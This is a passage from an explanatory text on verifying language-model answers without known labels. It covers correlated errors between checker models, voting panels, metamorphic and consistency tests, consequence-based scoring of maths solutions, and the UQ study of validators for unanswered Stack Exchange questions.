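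FA = *p*₁*p*₂ + *ρ*√(*p*₁(1 − *p*₁)) √(*p*₂(1 − *p*₂)).

The first term is the overlap that chance alone would produce, and the second is the extra overlap from correlated errors. Suppose each model accepts 20 percent of false claims. If their errors are independent, both accept 0.2 × 0.2, or 4 percent. With a correlation of 0.5, the second term adds 0.5 × 0.4 × 0.4, or 8 percent, for a total of 12 percent. In the worst case, both models accept the same 20 percent, and the second catches no errors that the first missed.

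This makes a large difference when few answers are correct. In the earlier case of 1,000 answers with 50 correct, suppose for simplicity that both models accept all 50. One model alone would also accept 190 wrong answers, for a precision of 21 percent. Requiring both to accept would cut that to 38 wrong answers if their errors were independent, raising precision to 57 percent. If their errors had a correlation of 0.5, both would accept 114 wrong answers, and precision would be only 30 percent.

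Gorbett and colleagues had 15 open-weight models, from 1.7 to 405 billion parameters, label claims from five datasets as true or false. Three of the datasets covered questions about a passage, whether one sentence follows from another, and whether a film review is positive. On these, 8 to 37 percent of the claims that a typical pair of models both labeled true were false, even after correcting for the models' bias toward answering "true". On simple statements, such as comparisons of two numbers, the figure was below 3 percent.

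The models had to give a verdict without reasoning, so current systems would probably do better on the same claims. But half of these claims were true. If fewer were true, a larger share of the claims both models accept would be false. Errors may also overlap more when one model checks text that another has written, which the experiment didn't test. Contradiction tests can expose some of these shared errors without labels, but not those where both models are consistently wrong.

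Gorbett and colleagues found that pairing models from different families changed little in how often both accepted the same false claim, although pairing models from different companies is common advice. They tested truth probes, small classifiers that read a model's internal activity, so the result may not carry over exactly to written answers. With one type of probe, pairing across families lowered the average error correlation from 0.36 to 0.26, but the share of false claims that both models accepted fell only from 9.8 to 8.9 percent. With the other type, that share rose from 8.4 to 8.9 percent. The share for individual pairs ranged from 0.5 to 29 percent, so the choice of pair mattered far more than whether the two models came from the same family.

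A more accurate second model is usually a better choice than one that is merely different. In the worked example, the formula gives a false agreement rate of 12 percent. Lowering the correlation from 0.5 to 0.4 reduces that rate to 10.4 percent, while lowering both error rates from 20 to 15 percent reduces it to 8.6 percent.

### Voting across many models

A majority vote among several models can be less accurate than the best single model. *Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law?* (Manrique, Gutiérrez and colleagues, 2026) tested 15 models on 305 multiple-choice questions. The majority vote scored 0.843, while the best single model, Gemini 3.1 Pro, scored 0.905. At least one model was right on 98.4 percent of the questions, but the vote often failed to pick its answer. When models got a question wrong, they chose the same wrong option 87 percent of the time on average. Each question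 had only three wrong options, so some of that overlap is due to chance.

The 15 models averaged about 0.75, and the majority vote beat eleven of them, so Manrique and colleagues go too far in concluding that majority voting doesn't help. The vote would probably have improved on a model picked at random, though it did worse than the best model. Identifying the best model requires labels or a published test on similar questions.

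They also found that models grouped by ability rather than by company. For example, Claude Opus 4.5 agreed more with Gemini than with Claude Sonnet 4.5. This is only limited evidence about shared mistakes, because two accurate models will often agree just by being right.

A vote among models always returns an answer that some model gave, so it must fail when every model is wrong. *When Does Combining Language Models Help?* (Chen, 2026) examined this limit. All 67 models in the study failed on 17 of 330 competition maths problems, or 5.2 percent. An estimate based on the correlations between pairs of models predicted only 2.3 percent.

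Pairwise correlations between models' errors don't determine how often all the models fail together. Suppose three models, A, B and C, each get two of four questions wrong. In one case, A and B fail on the first question, A and C on the second, B and C on the third, and nobody on the fourth. In another case, all three fail on the first question, and each fails alone on one of the others. Every pair fails together exactly once in both cases, so the correlations are identical. But all three fail together on a quarter of the questions in the second case and on none in the first.

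Chen also tested votes by every group of three models from a set of 15. On average, the vote scored 10 points below the group's best model on a harder test and 2 points below it on an easier mix, because weaker models outvoted a stronger one. Among models of similar quality, a vote of three different models scored about 2.7 points higher than three samples from the best one.

Models from different companies also share errors. Ding found that GPT-4.1 and Claude Sonnet 4.6 chose the same wrong option on 10 of the 14 science questions that both got wrong. About 5 matches would be expected by chance, given how often each model picks each letter. The sample is small, but the result fits the other evidence.

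### Where a panel does well

The strongest case for polling comes from *LLMs as a Jury* (Liu, 2026), in which one model wrote 12 candidate solutions to each problem. Four models from different companies then solved the problem without seeing the candidates or each other's work, and Liu used their most common answer to select a candidate. Liu compared this method with self-consistency and with four reward models, which are models trained to score solutions. The table gives the percentage of problems on which each method selected a correct answer.

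| Test (number of problems) | Self-consistency | Best of the four reward models | Panel | Best possible choice |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| MATH-500, competition maths (500) | 95.2 | 95.6 | 96.6 | 98.6 |
| AIME 2024, harder competition maths (30) | 36.7 | 56.7 | 56.7 | 56.7 |
| AIME 2025 (30) | 33.3 | 36.7 | 40.0 | 43.3 |
| GPQA Diamond, science (198) | 33.3 | 32.3 | 35.9 | 53.0 |

The panel matched or beat every reward model on every test without labelled training data. Its lead over the best reward model on MATH-500 and GPQA was small enough that it could be due to chance, and each AIME test has only 30 problems. The panel is still useful, particularly in fields where nobody has trained a reward model.

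Liu attributes the advantage to errors that overlap less. The error correlation was 0.68 between samples from one model, 0.52 between models of the same family and 0.47 across families. Most of the drop comes from using a second model, and little from choosing one from another company, which fits what Gorbett and colleagues found. Stronger models don't fully explain the gain, because distinct models still beat repeated samples of one model by 12.5 to 16.7 points on AIME 2024 when panel size and average accuracy were held equal. More samples didn't make up the difference. On the same test, 32 samples from one model reached 43.3 percent, while one answer from each of the four models reached 70 percent.

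Agreement between models is strong evidence that an answer is correct only if the models don't share a misconception. The four models agreed unanimously on 85 percent of MATH-500 problems, and those answers were right 99.5 percent of the time. On GPQA, unanimous answers were right only 76.9 percent of the time. Liu looked at some of the shared mistakes on GPQA and found that the models had all applied the same rule of thumb, such as giving a quantity in the usual textbook unit. Liu also concedes that the vote doesn't beat the strongest model when the models differ greatly in ability.

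Much of the apparent conflict between these studies comes from the kind of answer the models had to give. Gorbett and colleagues used true-or-false claims, which leave only one way to be wrong, so two models that both fail on a claim must agree. A wrong answer to a maths problem can be almost any number. In Althoubi's data, when the smaller Qwen3 model ran with reasoning on, two wrong answers matched 26 percent of the time on AIME problems and 77 percent of the time on four-option science questions.

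Open questions can make it more common for every model to fail. When Chen removed the options from 79 science questions, the number that every model failed rose from 0 to 10. But without options, models that fail together are less likely to give the same wrong answer, so the user has a better chance of noticing the failure.

Panels also do well at routine sorting. In *Wisdom of the AI Crowd*, de-Marcos, Goyanes and Domínguez-Díaz (2026) had eleven models assign texts to fixed categories. When the models sorted encyclopedia summaries into 14 types, their majority vote had an average F1 of 0.987 against human labels. Across the tasks, the majority vote often matched or beat the best single model. It did less well at judging why one scientific paper cites another, where the categories need more interpretation.

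### When polling is worth its cost

Polling several models is worth paying for when the models are about equally good, the question has a short, definite answer and many possible wrong ones, and the user will act on a disagreement. If one model is clearly best, the user should rely on it and spend the money on another kind of check.

Liu ran two models on every problem and called the other two only if the first two disagreed. This matched the accuracy of running all four models, with an average of 2.2 calls per problem on MATH-500 and 3.2 on AIME 2024.

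The owner could start by asking two strong models, in separate conversations and without showing either one the other's answer, which provision or decision would be most likely to void the clause. This is better than asking whether the clause is enforceable, because that question has few possible answers and models may share the lay belief that courts enforce unfair terms. If the models name different provisions or decisions, the owner has a specific question for a lawyer. If they name the same one, the owner can look it up, but the models' agreement on how a court would apply it is weak evidence.

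## Tests for contradictions and tests by consequences

Asking the same question again reveals only mistakes that vary from one answer to the next. Asking a different question can reveal more if the user knows how the correct answers to the two questions must relate. If a model answers that the liability clause is enforceable in one conversation and unenforceable in another, the business owner can tell that one of the answers is wrong without knowing contract law.

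### How testers check programs without knowing the right output

Software testers often have no way to tell whether a program's output is correct, or no practical way, and they call this the oracle problem. *Bidirectional Empowerment of Metamorphic Testing and Large Language Models* (2026), a survey, names language models as a prime example.

A user can sometimes detect a route planner's mistake without knowing the length of the shortest route between two addresses. If the city has no one-way streets, the shortest route from A to B must be as long as the shortest route from B to A. A planner that gives 41 kilometres in one direction and 38 in the other has made at least one mistake.

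The rule about the two directions is a metamorphic relation, a known link between the correct outputs for related inputs. Tsong Chen, Shing Cheung and Shiu Ming Yiu proposed testing programs this way in a 1998 technical report, *Metamorphic Testing*. They wanted to get more out of tests that a program had apparently passed, by deriving new tests from them. In symbols, for a program *f* and inputs *x*₁ to *xₙ*,

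*P*(*x*₁, …, *xₙ*) ⇒ *Q*(*f*(*x*₁), …, *f*(*xₙ*)).

*P* is the relation between the inputs (the second input swaps the first's start and destination), and *Q* is the relation that correct outputs must then satisfy (the lengths are equal). The tester has to be sure that *P* implies *Q* but doesn't need to know any of the correct outputs.

The owner can apply three such relations to a language model, again putting each question in a new conversation.

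| Relation | First question | Second question | Sign of an error |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Negation | Is the cap enforceable against a claim for ordinary negligence? | Is the cap unenforceable against a claim for ordinary negligence? | The same answer to both |
| Paraphrase | Is the cap enforceable against a claim for ordinary negligence? | If the provider was merely careless, does the cap still limit what it owes? | Different answers |
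| A change that must not matter | I am the customer. Is the cap enforceable against a claim for ordinary negligence? | I am the provider. Is the cap enforceable against a claim for ordinary negligence? | Different answers |

A model that leans towards whoever is asking would fail the last test, even if it gave each side the same answer every time.

In *Metamorphic Testing of Large Language Models for Natural Language Processing*, Cho, Ruberto and Terragni (2025) exposed an error in GPT-4 by paraphrasing its input. They asked the model whether a sentence about a man playing implied that he was performing. GPT-4 correctly answered no, since he could have been playing at home, but answered yes after the paraphrase. The contradiction revealed the error without anyone having to know which answer was right.

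Cho and colleagues collected 191 relations from earlier research and ran 36 of them in about 560,000 tests on GPT-4 and two open models. The models violated the relation in 18 percent of the tests, but when the researchers checked 937 violations by hand, only about 60 percent were real errors. The models are old, but tests of newer ones will still produce false alarms because a small change in wording can change the correct answer. For example, "void" and "unenforceable" look like synonyms to a layperson, but lawyers distinguish them. An owner who swaps one for the other might get two different answers that are both right.

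### Consistency checks on chess, forecasts and bail

*Evaluating Superhuman Models with Consistency Checks* (Fluri, Paleka and Tramèr, 2023) proposes using such relations to test models that outperform people, because no person can then judge whether the answers are correct. Chess engines already outperform people. No grandmaster can say whether an engine's evaluation of a difficult position is right, but even a beginner can check that the evaluation stays the same when the board is rotated, since rotation doesn't change who is winning if there are no pawns and no castling.

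Leela Chess Zero, a superhuman engine, scores positions from −1 for a loss to 1 for a win. On 200,000 positions without pawns, rotating or mirroring the board changed the score by more than 0.25 in 0.6 percent of cases. In one position from a master-level game, Leela gave Black a 68 percent chance of winning and recommended a move, but after that move it put Black's chance at zero. A search that evolved positions to provoke contradictions found up to nine times as many serious failures as random sampling, so finding no contradictions means little unless the tester has searched hard for them.

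For forecasting, Fluri and colleagues used questions about events that hadn't happened yet. They scored each contradiction from 0 to 1 and counted those above 0.2 as strong.

| What a consistent forecaster must satisfy | Strong violations, GPT-3.5-turbo | Strong violations, GPT-4 |
| --- | --- | --- |
| The chances that an event will and won't happen add up to 100 percent | 52.6% | 10.9% |
| Rewording the question doesn't change the forecast | 30.8% | 12.5% |
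| Some quantities move only one way over time (the 100-metre world record can't get slower) | 42.0% | 16.0% |
| The chance of A times the chance of B given A equals the chance of B times the chance of A given B | 68.6% | 58.8% |

Chance variation between runs explained less than a fifth of the strong violations in the rewording test, so most of them were errors that repeating the same question would have missed.

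The legal test used real criminal records. GPT-3.5-turbo decided whether to grant bail to 1,560 suspects, then decided again after the researchers had made each record clearly better or worse. In 78 cases (5 percent), the model refused bail on the original record but granted it on a worse one. This failure rate is much lower than in forecasting, but it doesn't show that the bail decisions were better. Each case had only a few features, which makes it easy to apply a simple rule consistently, and even a model that refused bail to everyone would have passed.

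Current models rarely fail the simple checks. Potash (2026), in *Latent Coherence*, tested seven of them, including GPT-6.1 Sol and Claude Opus 5.5, and found that their probabilities for a set of exclusive possibilities added up to almost exactly 100 percent. Potash then tried something harder. In one item, three news sources with different track records report on whether a textile plant will close. The model estimates the chance of closure directly. In separate conversations, it estimates how likely it is that one of the sources, the Gazette, is careful, and how likely closure would be if the Gazette were careful or careless. The law of total probability links these answers:

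P(closes) = P(careful) × P(closes if careful) + P(careless) × P(closes if careless).

With the correct values, the right-hand side is 0.258 × 0.114 + 0.742 × 0.374 = 0.307, so the direct answer should also be 0.307. GPT-6.1 Sol and Claude Opus 5.5 missed by less than two percentage points on average. Claude Haiku 5.5, Gemini 3.8 Flash and DeepSeek V4-Pro had larger inconsistencies, which remained when Potash reworded the questions.

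A large mismatch is a useful warning of error. Within every model, answers with a large mismatch (about 12 percentage points or more, near the middle of the scale) were on average 2.2 to 4.8 times as far from the truth as answers with almost none. The two best models had only six large mismatches between them, so the ratio means little for them. The link is partly arithmetic, because two estimates that are far apart can't both be close to the truth. The mismatch doesn't show which estimate to discard, though. When the two estimates disagreed, the direct one was usually worse for Gemini but usually better for Haiku and DeepSeek.

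### A lower bound on shared errors

Contradictions can also reveal something about two checkers that agree. The formula for their shared error depends on how often each checker accepts false claims, so calculating it requires labels. Gorbett and colleagues derive a lower bound on this error that can be calculated without labels.

They pair each claim with a complement, so that exactly one of the two is true. An example is "sixty-one is larger than seventy-two" and "sixty-one is smaller than seventy-two". Each checker judges the two claims separately. One that accepts both has certainly accepted a false claim, even if nobody knows which claim that is. If two checkers both accept both claims, they have accepted the same false claim. Therefore

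share of pairs on which both checkers accept both claims ≤ share of pairs on which both accept the false claim.

The left-hand side is the consistency floor, which anyone can compute from the verdicts alone. Suppose two checkers judge 100 pairs and both accept the false claim in 10 of them. In 6 of those 10, both also accept the true claim. The floor is then 6 percent, and the true rate of shared error is 10 percent.

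In the other 4 pairs, at least one checker accepted the false claim and rejected the true one, which Gorbett and colleagues call a flip. If both checkers flip, they agree that sixty-one is larger than seventy-two and that it isn't smaller. Anyone who can compare the numbers sees the mistake, but the same verdicts on two claims about contract law would look just like two checkers agreeing on the truth. If only one checker flips, the other contradicts itself, but the verdicts still don't show whether the claim they both accepted is false.

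Without labels, the only upper bound on shared errors is the share of pairs on which both checkers accept the same claim. For two checkers that usually agree, this could be 90 percent or more. At 90 percent, the user would learn only that shared errors occur on between 6 and 90 percent of pairs. Gorbett and colleagues prove that no calculation from the verdicts alone can narrow this range without further assumptions.

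In their experiments, the floor caught 71 to 98 percent of the shared errors in the models' written verdicts, depending on the dataset. Much of this came from the models' bias toward answering yes, which leads them to accept both claims. After a correction for this bias, the floor caught 30 to 78 percent.

The guarantee fails if both claims in a pair can be true. A checker could reasonably accept both "the clause is enforceable" and "the clause is unenforceable", because a cap may hold against ordinary negligence but not gross negligence. The owner's questions in the table above specify ordinary negligence for this reason.

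### Why consistent falsehoods pass

A contradiction proves that something is wrong, but finding none is only weak evidence that the answers are right. A model that has learned a repealed rule, or the lay belief that courts enforce unfair terms, can give consistent answers that are wrong. Consistent answers can also be uninformative. *Beyond Calibration* (2026) describes a system that, on questions with three possible answers, gives each answer a probability of 1/3 and its negation 2/3. The system passes every check in that study but gives no information about which answer is correct.

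Still, consistency tends to go with accuracy among models that nobody has tuned to pass the checks. *Consistency Checks for Language Model Forecasters* (Paleka, Sudhir and colleagues, 2024) measures inconsistency by the profit a bettor could guarantee by trading against the forecasts. If a forecaster gives each of the two main US parties a 60 percent chance of winning an election, the bettor can sell it a bet on each party for 60 cents that pays $1 if that party wins. The bettor collects $1.20 and pays out at most $1.

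For a check on conditional probabilities, this measure's correlation with the forecasters' actual errors was 0.92 on questions from forecasting websites and 0.71 on questions from news articles. For a check on negation, it was 0.60 on the website questions and −0.36 on the news questions, so passing that check is weak evidence of accuracy. The number of forecasters was small, and stronger models tend to be both more consistent and more accurate, which may explain some of the correlation.

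The link between consistency and accuracy weakens when forecasts are optimised for consistency. Paleka and colleagues adjusted GPT-4o mini's forecasts to remove particular contradictions. The forecasts improved on the checks used for the adjustment, but did not reliably improve on other checks or in accuracy. Fluri and colleagues had seen something similar when they prompted GPT-4 to consider each question together with its opposite. Strong violations of the negation check fell from 10.9 to 2.9 percent, while strong violations of the rewording check rose from 12.5 to 17.3 percent.

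The clearest evidence comes from *Logically Consistent Accurate Forecasts* (Yuan, Alur and colleagues, 2026), which tested several ways of repairing contradictions in the forecasts of a GPT-5.1 model that could search the news. An example of a contradiction is giving a higher probability that a candidate wins by at least 5 percent than that the candidate wins by at least 1 percent. The errors in the table are Brier scores, the average squared difference between the forecast and the outcome (1 if the event occurred, 0 if it didn't).

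| Repair | Contradictions | Forecast error |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Move the numbers to the nearest consistent set | All removed | 2.8% lower |
| Have a language model reconcile them, without special training | All removed | 4.0% higher |
| Train a small model to reconcile them by reading the forecaster's reasoning | Reduced by 82 to 90% | 9.3% lower |

The first two repairs pass every check, but one made the forecasts better and the other made them worse. The most accurate forecasts still contained some contradictions. Yuan and colleagues trained the third repair on how real events had turned out as well as on consistency, so it used labels.

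A developer might therefore improve a model by training it to be consistent, and *Revealed Rationality* (2026) proposes a training penalty for inconsistency. But the training can also make wrong answers more likely to pass, which raises *f* in the validator formula and makes a pass less informative. Gorbett and colleagues saw this effect in their truth probes, some of which they trained on both claims of each pair and others on only one. In seven of eight comparisons, the floor caught a smaller share of the shared errors when the probes were trained on both. On questions about a passage, it caught 20 percent of these errors for one type of probe after training on single claims and 5 percent after training on pairs.

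Users can partly compensate by choosing relations that a developer is unlikely to have trained on. If the model's output is that the cap doesn't protect a grossly negligent provider, the owner can ask whether it protects one that deleted the records on purpose. A yes would be suspicious, because deliberate deletion is worse than gross negligence.

### Judging a solution by what it helps to solve

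Contradiction tests compare answers that are all unverified. But a question that nobody can check sometimes has closely related questions with known answers, which give the user something firmer to test against. Son, Yang and colleagues (2026), in *Judging What We Cannot Solve*, use such questions to rank candidate solutions to research-level maths problems. They assume that a correct solution contains a method that also works on related problems, while a wrong one will usually mislead.

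A model, called the solver, receives the original problem, one candidate solution and a neighbouring problem with a known answer. It tries the neighbouring problem many times, and the candidate's score is the share of attempts that succeed. Son and colleagues call this score consequence-based utility:

*U*(*C*) = (1 / (*K* × *T*)) × Σ*ₖ* Σ*ₜ* *v*(*k*, *t*).

*C* is the candidate, *K* is the number of neighbouring problems and *T* is the number of attempts at each. The term *v*(*k*, *t*) is 1 if attempt *t* at problem *k* gives the known answer and 0 if it doesn't. Suppose the solver makes ten attempts at each of two neighbouring problems. If it succeeds 7 and 9 times after reading candidate A, A scores 16/20, or 0.80. If it succeeds 2 and 3 times after reading candidate B, B scores 5/20, or 0.25, so the user should prefer A.

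One of their problems concerns a Hecke algebra, a system of objects that can be added and multiplied, built here from a large group of symmetries known as D₈. The task is to add up certain special elements, square the sum and find the total of the resulting coefficients. The special elements add up to the algebra's version of the number 1, and squaring 1 changes nothing, so this seemingly enormous calculation reduces to counting the special elements. There are as many of them as there are "left cells", the classes into which the theory sorts the symmetries, so the answer is 11,504.

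One wrong candidate solution followed this argument almost to the end, but then counted a different kind of object and got 170. To a reader who doesn't know the theory, it looks much like the correct solutions. But the answer is known for a neighbouring problem, which is the same question for another group, E₇. A solver that copies the wrong candidate's method will count the wrong objects there too and get the wrong answer.

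Son and colleagues tested the method on 70 problems written by mathematicians, who also supplied up to two neighbouring problems for each. Every original problem came with one expert-written solution and nine from language models, of which four were correct and five wrong. The best of the models they tried, Gemini 3 Pro, solved 47 percent of the problems. The baseline was a judge, the same model prompted to read each solution and grade it from 1 to 10. Both methods had 64 runs to average over. With OpenAI's open model GPT-OSS-120B, the results were:

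| Measure | Judge | Consequence-based utility |
| --- | --- | --- |
| The top-ranked solution is correct | 67.2% | 76.3% |
| A correct solution scores higher than a wrong one (AUC) | 71.4% | 79.6% |
| The expert's solution scores above the average wrong one | 48.6% | 82.9% |

AUC is the same as the AUROC used earlier for semantic entropy, so guessing would give 50 percent. The nine-point gain in the top choice is only about six problems out of 70, but utility beat the judge on the first two measures with all four models tested. In the last row, the judge did no better than chance at ranking the expert's solution above the average wrong one. Son and colleagues suspect that the judge favoured long, conventionally formatted text, whereas the experts often wrote tersely.

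About half of the candidates were correct, which is a generous base rate for research problems. The validator formula gives some idea of what would happen at a lower one. With Qwen3-235B, another open model, the judge scored 90 percent of the correct model-written solutions above the average for their problem, but also 53 percent of the wrong ones. Utility did so for 52 percent of the correct ones and at most 14 percent of the wrong ones. If only 5 percent of candidates were correct and these rates still held, accepting everything above average would give a precision of about 8 percent with the judge and 16 percent with utility. Utility would do better, but most accepted solutions would still be wrong. (The rates might well change, since the average depends on the other candidates.)

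The advantage disappears on easier problems. On one set of competition problems, the judge's top choice was correct 93.5 percent of the time and utility's 85.6 percent. The solver could often solve the neighbouring problems whichever candidate solution it had read, so its success was weak evidence that the candidate was correct. Neighbouring problems that are too hard don't help either, because the solver gets them wrong even after reading a correct solution to the original problem.

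Someone also has to supply the neighbouring problems and their answers. Son and colleagues paid about $600 for each expert-written package of a main problem, its neighbours and their solutions. They also tried generating neighbours automatically, keeping only those for which three strong models gave the same answer. Selecting by utility again outperformed the judge by 27 to 36 points. This evidence is weaker because models also decided which candidate solutions were correct.

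A high score also doesn't prove that the candidate is right. A solution to the Hecke problem could explain that the answer is the number of left cells but miscount them as 11,540. It would still teach the solver what it needs for E₇. Conversely, a correct solution that skips the crucial steps may teach nothing. Among 112 wrong solutions that scored above average with the judge but below average on utility, 71 percent left out steps that a reader would need. Utility therefore partly measures how well a solution explains its method, which is related to correctness but not the same.

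Son and colleagues have not yet tested the method outside mathematics or on open problems. To try a rough legal version, the owner could ask the model to state the rule behind its answer and apply that rule to past disputes, then compare the results with the courts' decisions. The disputes would have to be obscure or recent, because a model that has memorized the rulings could reproduce them whatever the rule.

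## Language models screening answers to unsolved questions

Contradiction tests and neighbouring problems only work if someone can think of a suitable second question. Using a language model as a judge takes much less effort, because the user only has to show it the question and the answer and ask whether the answer is correct. A judge can be used in any field, costs little to run and always gives a verdict, but it is hard to tell how reliable the verdict is when nobody knows the correct answer.

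In *UQ*, Nie, Liu and colleagues (2025) collected 500 unanswered questions, built validators from language models to screen proposed answers, and asked experts to review the answers that passed.

### Five hundred questions without answers

The questions come from Stack Exchange, a network of websites where people answer each other's questions. Nie and colleagues started with about three million unanswered questions from 80 of the sites. They kept those that were at least two years old, had no answers at all and had enough views and votes, which left 33,916. Language models then removed questions that seemed unclear, subjective, impossible or too easy, leaving 7,685. Human reviewers picked the final 500. On the busiest sites, they mostly took the questions with the most votes.

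More than 300 of the 500 questions come from two mathematics sites. One asks for the largest possible volume of a polyhedron whose edges have a total length of 1. Another 35 questions come from a science fiction site, where people often describe a half-remembered plot and ask for the book's title. Law was one of the 80 sites, but none of its questions passed the filtering, so the results are only indirect evidence for the business owner.

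"Unsolved" here means that nobody had posted an answer. Some of the questions may be open research problems, while others may be answered in a book that no visitor to the site had read. Nie and colleagues acknowledge that some may have gone unanswered only because they got little attention.

### The validator, step by step

The main validator puts each answer through three checks in a fixed order.

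1. A model reads the answer, infers what question it responds to, and compares that with the real question. An essay on the polyhedron with the largest volume for a given surface area would fail, however good it was, because the real question fixes the total edge length.
2. A model looks for factual, arithmetic and logical errors in the answer.
3. A model judges whether the answer is correct and complete.

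The validator runs each check three times, and all three runs must be favourable before the answer moves on, so an answer needs nine favourable verdicts in a row. Nie and colleagues made the validator strict because experts have to read whatever it accepts, and wrong answers to hard questions often look promising.

### An exam in place of the real questions

Measuring precision and recall requires known answers, so Nie and colleagues developed their validators on a surrogate dataset of similar questions whose answers are known. They drew 500 questions, none of them multiple-choice, from Humanity's Last Exam, a collection of very hard questions written by experts in many fields. Five models answered the questions, and the validators judged their answers without seeing the answer key.

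The exam results apply to unsolved questions only if validators behave similarly on both. Nie and colleagues ran the same validators on 30 Stack Exchange questions with known answers, selected by otherwise similar criteria, and found much the same pattern. That is reassuring, but 30 questions is a small sample, and answered questions may differ from unsolved ones. Surrogates also become outdated quickly. The best score on the exam rose from 9.1 to 26.6 percent within weeks of its release, and any validator's precision looks better when more of the answers it screens are correct.

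A judge was expected to be of some use because models were better at checking answers than at producing them, a difference called the generation-verification gap. OpenAI's o3 answered about 20 percent of the exam questions correctly, but 65 percent of its verdicts on other models' answers were right. Verdict accuracy also rose faster than answer accuracy from weaker to stronger OpenAI models.

This comparison makes the gap look more impressive than it is. An exam answer can be almost anything, so random guessing scores close to zero, whereas random verdicts on whether answers are correct are right half the time. The other models in that comparison were weaker than o3, so at least about 80 percent of the answers o3 judged were wrong. Rejecting every answer unread would therefore have scored at least about 80 percent, compared with o3's 65 percent.

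The acceptance rates are better evidence that o3 can recognise correct answers. In a larger test, when Nie and colleagues simply asked it whether each answer was correct, it accepted 78 percent of the correct answers and 45 percent of the wrong ones. In the validator formula, *r* is well above *f*, but the gap is still much too small for questions this hard.

### What 85 percent accuracy amounts to

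The best validator in the study ran the three checks with both o3 and Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro and accepted an answer only if both models passed it. Its published accuracy was 85.4 percent, its precision 40 percent and its recall 24.6 percent. These rates imply that 65 of the 500 answers were correct. The validator accepted 40 answers, of which 16 were correct and 24 wrong, and rejected 460, of which 49 were correct and 411 wrong. The 85.4 percent accuracy therefore consists of 16 correct acceptances and 411 correct rejections.

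A validator that rejected every answer would have been right 435 times, or 87 percent of the time, which is a higher rate than any validator in the study reached. The same reconstruction works for several of the others, although a few answers seem to be missing from the counts for o3.

| Validator | Answers accepted | Correct among them | Precision | Recall | Accuracy |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
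| Reject everything | 0 | 0 | – | 0% | 87.0% |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet, simple question | 445 | 59 | 13.3% | 90.8% | 21.6% |
| o3, simple question | 246 | 51 | 20.7% | 78.5% | 58.1% |
| o3, three checks, three runs each | 71 | 22 | 31.0% | 34.4% | 81.7% |
| o3, three checks, five runs each | 61 | 16 | 26.2% | 25.4% | 81.5% |
| o3 and Gemini, three checks, three runs each | 40 | 16 | 40.0% | 24.6% | 85.4% |

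As in the earlier invented example, accuracy can't distinguish the best validator from a useless one, but precision can. Accepting answers at random would give a precision of 13 percent, the base rate. Claude 3.7 Sonnet achieved almost exactly that when asked the simple question, and the two-model validator tripled that precision. Anyone judging a validator with high accuracy therefore needs the base rate, to compare that accuracy with what rejecting everything, or accepting everything, would score.

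The same problem affects a small comparison with human reviewers. Nie and colleagues had four models answer 25 of the unsolved questions. For three of the models, every answer was wrong and the validator rejected them all, so it agreed with the reviewers on every answer. For Gemini, the validator accepted three answers and the reviewers accepted one, giving 92 percent agreement, whereas rejecting all 25 would have given 96 percent.

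### Stricter is not always better

The table shows no sign that making the validator stricter improves its low precision. Going from three runs per check to five reduced the number of wrong answers that o3 accepted from 49 to 45, but it also reduced the number of correct answers it accepted from 22 to 16. Precision therefore fell, though the counts are small enough for chance to explain the drop.

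Repetition does not catch consistent errors, whether a model is answering a question or judging an answer. A wrong answer that the judge approves every time will pass however often the validator repeats the check. More runs remove answers that get mixed verdicts, and many of those are correct. If the judge approves a particular correct answer 80 percent of the time and its verdicts are independent, that answer has only a 13 percent chance of nine approvals in a row.

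Adding a second model worked better. Requiring Gemini's approval as well as o3's cut the accepted wrong answers from 49 to 24 and the correct ones only from 22 to 16. The gain is plausible because the models' errors overlap only partly. However, the resulting precision of 40 percent is based on only 40 accepted answers, and the true figure could easily be anywhere from about 26 to 55 percent.

More judges don't always help, however. A majority vote of five models had a precision of 18 percent, compared with 22 percent for o3 alone with the same prompt, because the weaker models approved nearly everything. The model that answers best also isn't always the best judge. Gemini 2.5 Pro answered more exam questions correctly than o3 but was worse at judging answers when neither used the three checks.

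### Judges that favour their own answers

Claude 3.7 Sonnet's verdicts in the table imply that 89 percent of the answers were correct, but only 13 percent were. All the simple judges overrated the answers. Gemini especially overrated its own, OpenAI's models overrated one another's, and Claude overrated every model's.

This favouritism can occur even when a model doesn't recognise its own writing, because a model that reached a wrong answer through a misconception will probably judge the same reasoning correct when checking it. Either way, a user who asks a model to check its own answer is likely to get too favourable a verdict, and a model from the same developer may be little better.

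Nie and colleagues report that o3's three-check validator largely removed the bias, including the preference for OpenAI's models. They measured bias as the share of answers a validator accepts minus the share that are correct. The validator's bias was low because it accepted about as many answers (71) as were correct (64), but only 22 of the answers it accepted were correct. Low bias is therefore a poor guide to whether any particular verdict is right.

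Ranking models by how many of their answers a validator accepts is also risky because different judges have different biases. When Nie and colleagues had six validators rank five models, four of the models came first in at least one ranking. Only the strongest validator reproduced the true order. With unsolved questions, a user wouldn't know which ranking to believe.

### What the experts found

Nie and colleagues then had eight models answer all 500 unsolved questions and screened the answers with o3's three-check validator, which had 31 percent precision on the exam. The pass rate ranged from zero for GPT-4o to 15 percent for o3-pro. At least one answer passed for 144 of the questions.

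Experts, including some of the people who had asked the questions, checked answers to 91 of those 144. They found a correct answer to 10 questions, six in mathematics and the others in physics, statistics, programming and the history of computing. These are real successes, since the questions had gone unanswered for years. But for the other 81, about nine in ten of the questions checked, the experts found no correct answer among those they reviewed.

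That is well below the 31 percent from the exam, and a lower base rate could explain the difference. If the validator accepted correct and wrong answers at the same rates as on the exam, a precision of 11 percent would mean only about 4 percent of the models' answers were correct. The true precision may also be higher, because it is easier to prove an answer wrong than right, so the experts finished checking a larger share of the wrong ones. The checked answers show only that between 10 and 63 of the 144 questions had an accepted answer that was correct.

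A common fault in the accepted answers was citing publications that don't exist. The validator missed this because its models couldn't search the web. It makes sense to look up the sources before paying for nine model verdicts, and especially before asking an expert.

Nie and colleagues also set up a public website where experts could continue checking answers, but this effort seems to have stalled. In June 2026, the leaderboard in Stanford's *About Unsolved Questions* showed ten solved questions, the same number as in September 2025. GPT-5 had the most answers that passed the validator, 88, but no person had confirmed any of them. The leaderboard doesn't show how many of the 88 anyone has examined, and models can produce and screen answers far faster than volunteers can read them, so the lack of confirmed answers may only mean that nobody has looked.

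### Whether newer models judge better

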